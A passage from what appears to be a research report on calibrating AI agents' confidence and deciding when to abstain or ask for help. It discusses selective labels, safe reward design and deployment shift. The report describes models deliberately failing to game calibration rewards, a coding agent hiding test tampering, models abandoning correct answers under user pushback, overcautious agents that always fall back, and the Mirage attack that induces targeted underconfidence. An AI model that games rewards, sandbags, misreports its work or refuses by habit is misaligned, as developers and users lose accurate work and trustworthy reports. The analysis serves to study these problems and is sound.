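This difference can make an agent too doubtful even if it starts with no bias. Suppose an agent tries each new kind of task five times and gives up on it for good if fewer than four attempts succeed. It will abandon 26% of the kinds on which its true success rate is 80%. It will also continue with 19% of the kinds on which its true rate is 50%, but later failures can correct those errors, so the errors that last are the ones in which it doubts itself too much.

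In *From Relevance to Execution Utility*, Liang He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from selective labels in an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent uses "skills", packages of written instructions and code for particular jobs. Before each run, a small model called a gate predicts whether the chosen skills will earn any reward on the task, and skips the run if they probably won't. The researchers had already carried out all 288 runs, so they could hide the outcomes of skipped runs from the gate and then reveal a random share of them.

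| Share of skipped runs carried out anyway | Gate's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.557 |
| 5% | 0.582 |
| 10% | 0.591 |
| 20% | 0.608 |
| 50% | 0.674 |
| 100% | 0.745 |

With no exploration, the gate was only slightly better than chance. Results varied a lot with how the researchers divided the tasks, so neighbouring rows may not differ, but the overall trend is clear. Exploring 5% of the skipped runs helped little, probably because it revealed so few outcomes. Each test used about 88 runs, so if the gate skipped two-thirds of them, exploring 5% of those would have revealed about three extra outcomes. The number of outcomes revealed matters more than the percentage explored. Each task also appeared four times with slightly different skills, so some of the benefit of seeing every outcome may come from earlier runs of the same task.

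### Confidence that feeds on its own successes

An agent's confidence can also be self-confirming when the agent sees only favourable outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) studies models whose decisions affect the data they later retrain on. A toy case in one of its proofs fits the database agent well.

Suppose 10% of settings files label their addresses and 90% don't, and every update would in fact succeed. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which can be anything from 0 to 5. Its predicted chance of success is

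1 / (1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>) for labelled files, and 1 / (1 + e<sup>θ</sup>) for unlabelled files

and the agent acts if the prediction is at least 50%. At θ = 0 both predictions are 50%, so the agent acts on everything. At any higher value it acts only on labelled files.

If the developer could see the outcome of every task, the best setting would be θ = 0, because raising θ makes the prediction worse for the 90% of tasks with unlabelled files. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the log contains only updates with labelled files, all of them successful. Retraining on this log raises θ to its maximum of 5. The model then predicts a 99.3% chance of success for updates with labelled files and 0.7% for those with unlabelled files, although both always succeed.

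The problem isn't visible in the log. On the recorded tasks, log loss, a proper scoring rule on which lower is better, is 0.007. Over all tasks it is about 4.5, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%.

Valdrighi and colleagues use this case to prove that one round of retraining can move a model as far from the right setting as its range allows. The example is extreme because θ ties the two predictions together, so raising one lowers the other. In a more flexible model, doubt about unlabelled files might stay the same. But large models also apply what they learn from one kind of case to others, and no one could tell from the log whether they had done so correctly.

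### When the missing labels depend on people

People's decisions can hide outcomes as thoroughly as the agent's own. If developers always take over when an update touches the billing tables, the log can't show how the agent would have done. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' agreement as a label. When experts almost always make the choice that hides the outcome, whoever trains the agent assumes they are right and fills in the outcome they evidently expected.

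They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which cases to investigate. Only the investigated cases had data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. When the data was altered so that staff were always right to dismiss a case, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated cases didn't reveal the fault. Filling in the missing labels corrected much of it. On the real data, the method made little difference to measured accuracy, probably because staff rarely dismissed calls so consistently.

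The method is risky because experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend it to records in which only one expert saw each case. They check whether a prediction rests on the past decisions of several experts or just one or two, but accept that the data alone can't show whether agreement comes from knowledge or from a shared mistake. If developers keep the agent away from billing tables only out of habit, filling in "failure" for those cases would make the agent's unnecessary doubt permanent.

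Bias can also spread when an agent learns from the same people it asks for help. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, analyse a system that treats its helpers' answers as the truth. In terms of the database agent, suppose four of five developers know the new projects and guess on the old ones, while the fifth knows the old projects and guesses on the new ones. A guess is right half the time. If the agent asks a developer at random, the answers are right

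0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time on new projects

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time on old projects

Keswani and colleagues prove that this 30-point gap doesn't shrink as the system trains on its own combined answers. When the agent is right about an old project and a developer who is guessing disagrees, the agent learns to doubt a correct answer. It then sends more questions about old projects to people who are mostly guessing. They propose beginning by matching questions to the people likely to know the answer. This helped in their tests on two tasks, but it requires knowing in advance who is good at what.

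### Recovering the missing outcomes

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: the agent acts on a random share of the tasks it would decline | Whether its doubt was justified | Real failures | Tasks where one failure is unacceptable |
| Shadow run: the agent works on a copy while someone else does the real task | Whether its doubt was justified | A full extra run and a realistic copy | Consequences that the copy can't reproduce |
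| Random audit: an expert checks runs that nobody flagged | Failures that nobody noticed | The expert's time | Tasks the agent never attempted |
| Reweighting: rarely observed kinds of task count for more | The average over all tasks | Noisier estimates | Kinds of task with no recorded outcomes |
| Bounds: a range replaces the estimate | How much the missing outcomes could matter | Extra caution | Ranges too wide to settle the decision |

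Exploration suits tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, and it is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. In the earlier example where an error loses 30 hours of work, letting an agent with an 80% success rate act on 50 tasks would lose about 300 hours compared with asking. The result also wouldn't change what the agent does, because it should ask unless its success rate is above 99.4%.

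For the rest, shadow runs are safer. They would give the gate in Liang He and colleagues' study the full set of outcomes in the last row of its table, but they use up the computing time the gate was meant to save. Runs averaged 1 to 26 minutes, depending on the model, while the gate took less than a thousandth of a second. The developer should also record how well the person who took over the task did. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the share of cases an agent hands over doesn't measure what happens to them afterwards.

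Audits correct a different error, which is failures logged as successes. If an expert checks 200 random runs logged as successes and finds 6 hidden failures, the true share of failures among such runs is probably between about 1% and 6%. The developer can lower the agent's confidence accordingly. Audits don't help with the billing tasks that the agent always declines, because there are no attempts to check.

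Reweighting needs no new runs. Suppose there are 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. The agent acts on 90% of the easy tasks and succeeds at 95% of those, and it acts on 10% of the hard tasks and succeeds at 60% of those. The log shows 915 successes in 1,000 runs, or 91.5%. To correct this, the developer divides each outcome by its chance of being observed, so an easy run counts as 1 / 0.9 and a hard run as 1 / 0.1 = 10. The weighted success rate is

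(855 / 0.9 + 60 / 0.1) / 2,000 = 77.5%

which is the rate the agent would have if it did every task.

If the agent acted on only 1% of the hard tasks, reweighting would count each of those outcomes 100 times, and a single extra failure would lower the estimate by 5 points. If it acted on none of them, there would be no hard-task outcomes to reweight, and the estimate would rest on the easy tasks alone. This often happens when an agent has a fixed confidence threshold, because it never acts on anything below the threshold. A little random exploration avoids the problem by giving every task a known chance of being observed. Reweighting also fails if the choice of tasks depended on something the log doesn't contain, such as a developer's hunch about which hard tasks would go well.

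When outcomes are simply missing, the most honest option is to report bounds on the failure rate. In Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, 75 of the 1,869 planned runs were unavailable because execution had failed. The agents failed 1,184 of the other 1,794 runs, or 66%. The failure rate over all planned runs would be 63.3% if every missing run had succeeded and 67.4% if every one had failed, a gap that hardly matters. But if an agent declines 40% of its tasks and fails at 10% of the rest, its failure rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

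To narrow such ranges, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar chances of success. Suppose labelled files have an 80% success rate, and the chance can change by at most 10 percentage points for each step of difference between files. A file two steps away then has a chance between 60% and 100%. Their method trains the model against the worst case within each range. They tested it in a simulation of lending, where a bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants. Of the methods tested, theirs came closest to matching a model trained on every outcome. A common alternative, which combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, failed completely, perhaps because the bank's fixed threshold gave some applicants no chance of a loan.

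The weak point is the assumed limit on how fast the chance of success can change. If the limit is too tight, the range may not contain the true value. Valdrighi and colleagues note that, with a fixed threshold, one can't determine the right limit from accepted cases alone. When they had to estimate it, they used a small group of applicants the simulated bank had accepted at random.

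## Rewarding doubt without inviting the agent to game it

An agent learns whatever earns the most reward, so accurate labels aren't enough if another behaviour earns more than honest doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that tests that count only correct answers encourage language models to guess. But careless fixes can teach an agent to fail on purpose, or to fall back every time.

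### Making wrong answers cost something

Guessing pays on such tests because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues consider a quiz in which a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses points. The examiner picks a threshold *t* and deducts *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each error. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns, on average,

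*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is more than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The agent should answer if its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is the same decision rule as at the start of the report, because the formula for *c* gives *t* when success is worth 1, the fallback 0 and an error −*t* / (1 − *t*).

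A developer can write the penalty into the prompt or use it in training. One prompt in Mohamadi, Wang and Li's *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than about 99% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate training rewards for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

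However, each penalty teaches only one threshold. A database agent trained with a threshold of 90% learns whether its chance of success is above 90%, but training doesn't reward it for distinguishing 20% from 85%. It is therefore unprepared for the night, when the right threshold might be 40%.

### Why a proper scoring rule isn't enough

A stated confidence avoids this problem, because the developer can compare it with any threshold. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives the agent a reason to state it honestly. If the agent's true chance of success is *p* and it states *q*, its average Brier penalty is

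*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero when *q* = *p*, so an honest report gets the lowest penalty. The second term remains, and it is largest when *p* is 50%.

A weather forecaster can't avoid the second term because forecasters can't control the rain, but an agent chooses its own answers. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty. If reward depends only on accurate confidence, this scores better than an honest attempt, even on a question the agent would get right 99% of the time.

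Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, as the only reward. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets. When they rewarded only correct answers, the same model solved 95% of the easy problems in one of those datasets.

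The obvious repair is to add 1 point for a correct answer. An honest attempt then earns, on average,

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

With *p* = 0.3, this is 0.09. A deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0, so trying is better. But if a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than a deliberate error. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under three penalties. A deliberate error earns 0 in every case.

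| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Double Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the double penalty, failing on purpose earns an agent more expected reward than trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The logarithmic penalty raises that threshold to about 65%.

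In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed the version in the second column, which they called RLCR. They proved that it favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence in that answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. The RLCR model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50.

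On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, less than half the other model's 0.46 but still large. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, as one would expect if it had learned little beyond a single threshold.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out in general which rewards leave no reason to fail on purpose. A reward has to meet three conditions:

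- Higher confidence earns more for a right answer and less for a wrong one.
- Stating the true chance of success gives the best average reward.
- An honest agent earns more on average when its answer is more likely to be right.

A reward that meets the first two also meets the third if and only if, at a confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. When an honest agent's chance of success rises slightly, its average reward changes in proportion to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. This difference grows with confidence, so if it isn't negative near zero, it isn't negative at any higher confidence.

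RLCR just passes the check. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0. If the penalty were doubled, a right answer would earn 1 − 2 = −1, less than a wrong one, and the reward would fail. The logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. Developers can still use this penalty if they shrink it and rule out confidence close to 0% or 100%. Tan and colleagues saw no gaming when they cut it to about a fifth of its size, which is safe in theory as long as confidence stays between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

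They also proved that every safe reward is a mixture of Kalai and colleagues' penalties, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. Suppose the agent states a confidence *q* of 70%. The developer can treat this as a decision to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it, then add up the scores. If each threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², which is the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is therefore like training with the penalties for every threshold at once, with low thresholds counting most.

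### When models really do fail on purpose

A model can get a higher score by gaming an unsafe reward, but it may not discover how. The next table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after Tan and colleagues trained it on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
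| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the formula, in which failing on purpose increases the reward only when success is unlikely. The loss is also hard to notice, because a developer who saw more wrong answers on hard questions, each with suitably low confidence, might conclude that the model had become more honest about its limits.

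The outcome varied a lot between datasets. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another set, the double penalty had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

Damani and colleagues saw a similar contrast. In a toy task, Qwen2.5-7B had to guess which of five options would be drawn next after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect even though its accuracy was 0. With RLCR, its accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with the logarithmic penalty was 59.5%, only slightly below RLCR's, and they found no sign of gaming.

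The prompt in the toy task explicitly allowed the invalid answer at zero confidence, which made the trick easy to find. A model can learn to fail on purpose only if it sometimes does so during training, so chance and the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the incentive. Damani and colleagues suspect that model size and the data matter too. There is good reason to use a safe reward, since nobody can yet reliably predict when an unsafe one will cause trouble.

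A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards scored only 33% on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% when they rewarded correctness alone. The safe reward gave the model no incentive to fail these problems, so something else in the training presumably caused the lower score.

### Choosing which way to err

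All of these safe rewards that depend on confidence are highest, on average, when the agent states its true chance of success, but they differ in how much they penalize misstated confidence. The Brier penalty lowers the average reward equally whether the agent overstates or understates its confidence by 20 points. Tan and colleagues ordered safe rewards from those more lenient towards overconfidence to those more lenient towards underconfidence.

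A reward at the underconfident end gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated chance of success. If the true chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.339 for stating 70%, 0.292 for stating 50%, and 0.209 for stating 90%. Overstating by 20 points therefore lowers the average reward almost three times as much as understating by 20 points.

This shouldn't affect an agent whose estimate of its chance of success is exact. Real models learn imperfectly, and in the experiments their errors were mostly in the direction the reward favored. Models rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident. The trend held for three small open models, except in one case where many of the model's replies had an invalid format.

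The fallback's value *c* already accounts for the harm an error would do, such as wiping a database. If the developer also makes the agent understate its confidence as a precaution, the agent will count the same risk twice and ask too often.

### How an agent learns to give up

A developer could skip the stated confidence and reward the fallback directly, giving 1 for success, *c* for falling back and 0 for an error. This is the right incentive in theory, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in practice it can produce an agent that always falls back.

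Policy gradients, the usual training methods, let the agent try each task several times and make the better-than-average tries more likely. Suppose an untrained agent solves 10% of the tasks it attempts, and falling back earns 0.4. Attempting a task earns 0.1 on average, so training makes falling back more common. The agent might have reached 80% with practice, but once it falls back 999 times out of 1,000, it has only one real attempt in 1,000 to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. The agent in the previous section that handed over every billing update was stuck for a similar reason.

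They observed this in a maze where a small neural network could either look for the goal or walk down a clear passage to a safe square. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, the network soon learned to choose it every time under two standard methods. In further tests with one of those methods, the network ignored the safe square at a reward of 0.1, kept some success at 0.2, and ended up giving up at every value tested from 0.3 upwards.

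Their alternative, GracefulRL, trains the agent to maximise

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

Because the first term uses a logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% increases the term as much as raising the chance from 40% to 80%. This gives an agent that has nearly stopped trying a strong incentive to try again.

With this change, GracefulRL keeps the agent practising, but the agent makes some errors that a perfect decision-maker would avoid. Suppose attempts at a task succeed with a fixed chance *s* that is lower than *c*. Under the original reward, the agent should never attempt the task. The new objective is highest when the agent attempts it (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, this is 40% of the time, and half of those attempts fail. If *s* is above *c*, the agent does best under both versions by always trying.

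Even so, it greatly reduced errors on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", each with its own value of *c*. The most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Under that instruction, the model answered roughly a quarter of the problems and got about two-thirds of those right, compared with about 21% under the most optimistic instruction, assuming it always answered.

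The training used only mathematics, but some of the caution carried over to unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine. On a benchmark of such questions, the model's F1 score for abstaining was 0.677 with the cautious instruction, compared with 0.590 for a standard version of the model.

Minesweeper is closer to an agent's work, because one bad move ends the game. The fallback was to avoid mines until the turns ran out, even without finishing the board. Without a reward for this, Qwen3-4B-Instruct won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, with many of the errors late in the game, when it could earn a reward only by gambling. With *c* = 0.5, GracefulRL won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues think the fallback reward steered the model towards safer positions from which it could still win. With the same reward, an ordinary policy gradient method always chose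 the fallback.

The researchers did not test coding agents or long tasks. The method also requires someone to define a safe fallback, which is easy in Minesweeper but harder when an agent is halfway through changing a company's database.

### Doubt as a habit

Even under a safe reward, an agent may state its confidence out of habit. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Shuoyuan Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models almost always gave one of a few high confidence numbers. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and wrong answers showed the same pattern.

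When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had changed how often it gave each of a few familiar numbers until its average confidence was about right. If a model always says 95%, training can't reward it for saying 40% when 40% would score better. An agent that always falls back has the same problem. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues also got smaller improvements from Qwen3-8B than from the older Qwen2.5-7B.

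Wang and colleagues address this by widening the model's range of confidence before the reward-based training starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, right answers have a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the answers, but its reasoning only from the correct ones. This improved calibration and discrimination with five training methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

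Models can also ask for help out of habit, even when doing so is certain to lower their score. Jiahao You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or lose points to consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, consulting the expert left the model with −0.5 or less even when the expert was correct, while answering wrongly lost no points. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

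All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, but the value of asking had little effect on how often they asked. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no fee, should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6. Introducing a small fee increased requests by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of the models. With no points at stake, mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five models ask more often.

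These models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them worse at weighing costs. A broader test of 46 models, including recent commercial ones, also found the habit, but it varied widely. At the highest fee, 16 of them clearly asked for help more than half the time, while 18 did not clearly ask more than 5% of the time.

Fine-tuning cut the points that models lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%, but made their choices less consistent between situations where asking had the same value. A simpler solution, tested on eight models in a related task, was to have an outside program compare each model's confidence with the value of asking and choose the better option. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The program did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so the gain came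 from comparing the options properly, not from the models' ability to tell their good answers from bad ones.

A developer could do the same with the database agent. The agent would estimate its chance of success, and ordinary code would use that estimate and the current value of the developer's time to decide whether to ask.

### Rewarding the report separately

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to let the reward for a self-report change only the report. Damani and colleagues tested this by rewarding calibration alone in a model that had already learned the task. When training could change the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers at zero confidence. When training could change only the written analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones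 barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

OpenAI researchers have applied the same idea to reports of misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point by tampering with a test. If it lost that point by admitting the tampering, training would favour hiding it. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the point either way and earns more by admitting what it did.

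The model often confessed to faults that its answer had left out, and training improved this modestly. The method relies on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the confession's grader. If the grader can't see a fault, the model may get just as much reward for leaving it out of the confession, although this is a possible weakness, not an experimental finding.

Confessions also suit faults the agent knows about, such as deliberately skipping a check, better than sincere mistakes. An agent that mistook the live database for the disposable copy doesn't know it has anything to confess. A confession written after the command has run can't save the data, though it could provide a label for later training.

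### Users who push back

An agent's doubt can also give other people a way to influence it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 questions on mathematics and reasoning. They then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
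|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 right answers when told it was wrong and corrected only 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers when asked a mild question, and held up better against a flat contradiction. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be steadier. The results show that manipulating a model for gain could take little effort, though nobody in the test was trying to do so.

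Saadat and Nemzer conclude that good calibration doesn't protect a model from pressure. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their calibration score adds the stated confidence for right answers and subtracts it for wrong ones. This scoring rule is improper, since a model that is 60% sure gets its best average score by claiming to be 100% sure. A high score may therefore mostly reflect accuracy rather than calibration.

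Agents shouldn't ignore all objections, either. Like an override, an objection is evidence of error if the person objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. The challenges in this test weren't evidence of error, because every answer received them. An agent usually doesn't know whether an objection is informative, so it should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the objection, such as the number of customers in the database.

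Rewarding agreement plausibly makes models give in more often and makes their confidence less reliable, but there is little direct evidence for the second effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and then tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance, so the experiment did not show the collapse in the paper's title. The training was short and had little effect at first, so stronger training might do more harm.

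### Operators who misuse doubt

The company that runs a model can also exploit its doubt. If a lender's model refers applications elsewhere whenever it is unsure, the lender could avoid customers from a certain neighbourhood by making the model unsure about them, then claim the refusals were due to caution.

In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser and colleagues showed that an operator can make a model less confident on any chosen group of inputs by adding a term to its training loss. They demonstrated this attack, called Mirage, in experiments and did not report a case of a real company using it. A company that sells an agent could in principle use the same method to send certain customers' work to a slower or more expensive service.

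The attack makes the model underconfident about the chosen group. An auditor can check for this by comparing confidence with accuracy on a reference set of cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes using zero-knowledge proofs to stop the company from submitting invented confidence scores. This cryptographic technique lets the company prove that the scores came from the deployed model without revealing how the model works.

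The auditor can find the problem only if the reference set includes the people affected, and an overall average could still hide it. Suppose applicants from one neighbourhood make up 2% of the total, and the model is right about 95% of them but states 60% confidence. That gap of 0.35 adds only 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 to the overall ECE, so the auditor should check each group separately.

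## Keeping doubt accurate after deployment changes

An agent trained with accurate labels and a safe reward can still become unreliable after release. Its doubt depends on the tasks, inputs, agent version and overseers in its training data, and all of these can change. Such a change is called a deployment shift.

A reliability chart shows how the shift has affected the agent's calibration. The developer sorts runs into bands by stated confidence and plots each band's success rate. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points below the line mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

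### Four changes on a reliability chart

Suppose the database agent states 80% confidence on both routine updates and large migrations, although it succeeds at 90% of the updates and 70% of the migrations. As long as the two are equally common, its 80% predictions are perfectly calibrated. If migrations become nine-tenths of the work, the success rate for those predictions falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%, so the agent is overconfident even though neither kind of task has become harder. An agent that stated 90% for updates and 70% for migrations would have stayed calibrated and would simply have stated 70% more often.

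Unfamiliar inputs tend to make an agent's confidence less useful for telling which runs will succeed. If new customers keep their addresses in a file format the agent has never seen, runs at 90% confidence might now succeed 55% of the time, and runs at 60% confidence 50% of the time. Recalibration can lower the confidence scores to match these rates, as base-rate correction does when only the overall success rate has changed, but it can't restore the agent's lost ability to rank runs by their chance of success.

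An update can make an agent underconfident or overconfident. If the developer installs a better model but keeps a doubt signal trained on the old one's mistakes, the agent succeeds more often than its confidence predicts and asks for help too often. If the new model makes new kinds of mistakes, the agent succeeds less often than predicted in some confidence bands. The average over all bands can look fine when the two errors cancel out.

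A change in the overseers can make the chart look better than it should. Suppose the developer counts every command that nobody stopped as a success. In the 70% band, 30% of commands are wrong. If the developer stops 40% of the wrong ones and none of the good ones, the logged success rate is 88%. If the developer later stops only 5% of the wrong ones, the rate rises to 98.5%. The agent is no better than before, but retraining on this log would make it more confident.

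Overseers change their habits. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a time. Someone who checks in after forty minutes may still interrupt, but the override will then appear in the log many steps after the mistake.

### From mathematics to other questions

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested what happens to trained confidence when the questions change. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model stated its confidence before any reasoning and again after answering. The training target for the first statement was the model's success rate across its attempts at that problem. The target for the second was whether that particular answer was right.

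They then tested the second statement on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar question sets: GPQA (difficult science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always got wrong). The last column, calculated from the accuracy, shows the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its overall success rate.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
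|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
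| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On GPQA the larger model was almost as well calibrated as on mathematics, and on TriviaQA both models ranked their answers at least as well as on mathematics. SimpleQA was much harder. Average confidence there must have been at least 25% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger one to produce an ECE this high at 5% accuracy. The training still helped the larger model, whose ECE on SimpleQA had been 0.887 beforehand.

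The AUROC of about 0.67 on SimpleQA means that confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than chance, so recalibration would fix much of the calibration error. But recalibration needs checked answers from the new domain, and at 5% accuracy, 300 of them would include only about 15 correct ones.

Testing on familiar questions may not show which training method will stay calibrated when the questions change. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028 for the original, but much worse on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.529 compared with 0.296.

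### Robots in altered scenes

*VLAConf* (Dehao Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's chance of success from the internal state of the model that controls it. A small network scores how closely this state resembles those from successful demonstrations at the same step. A formula then turns the score into a probability, using two numbers fitted to runs with known outcomes.

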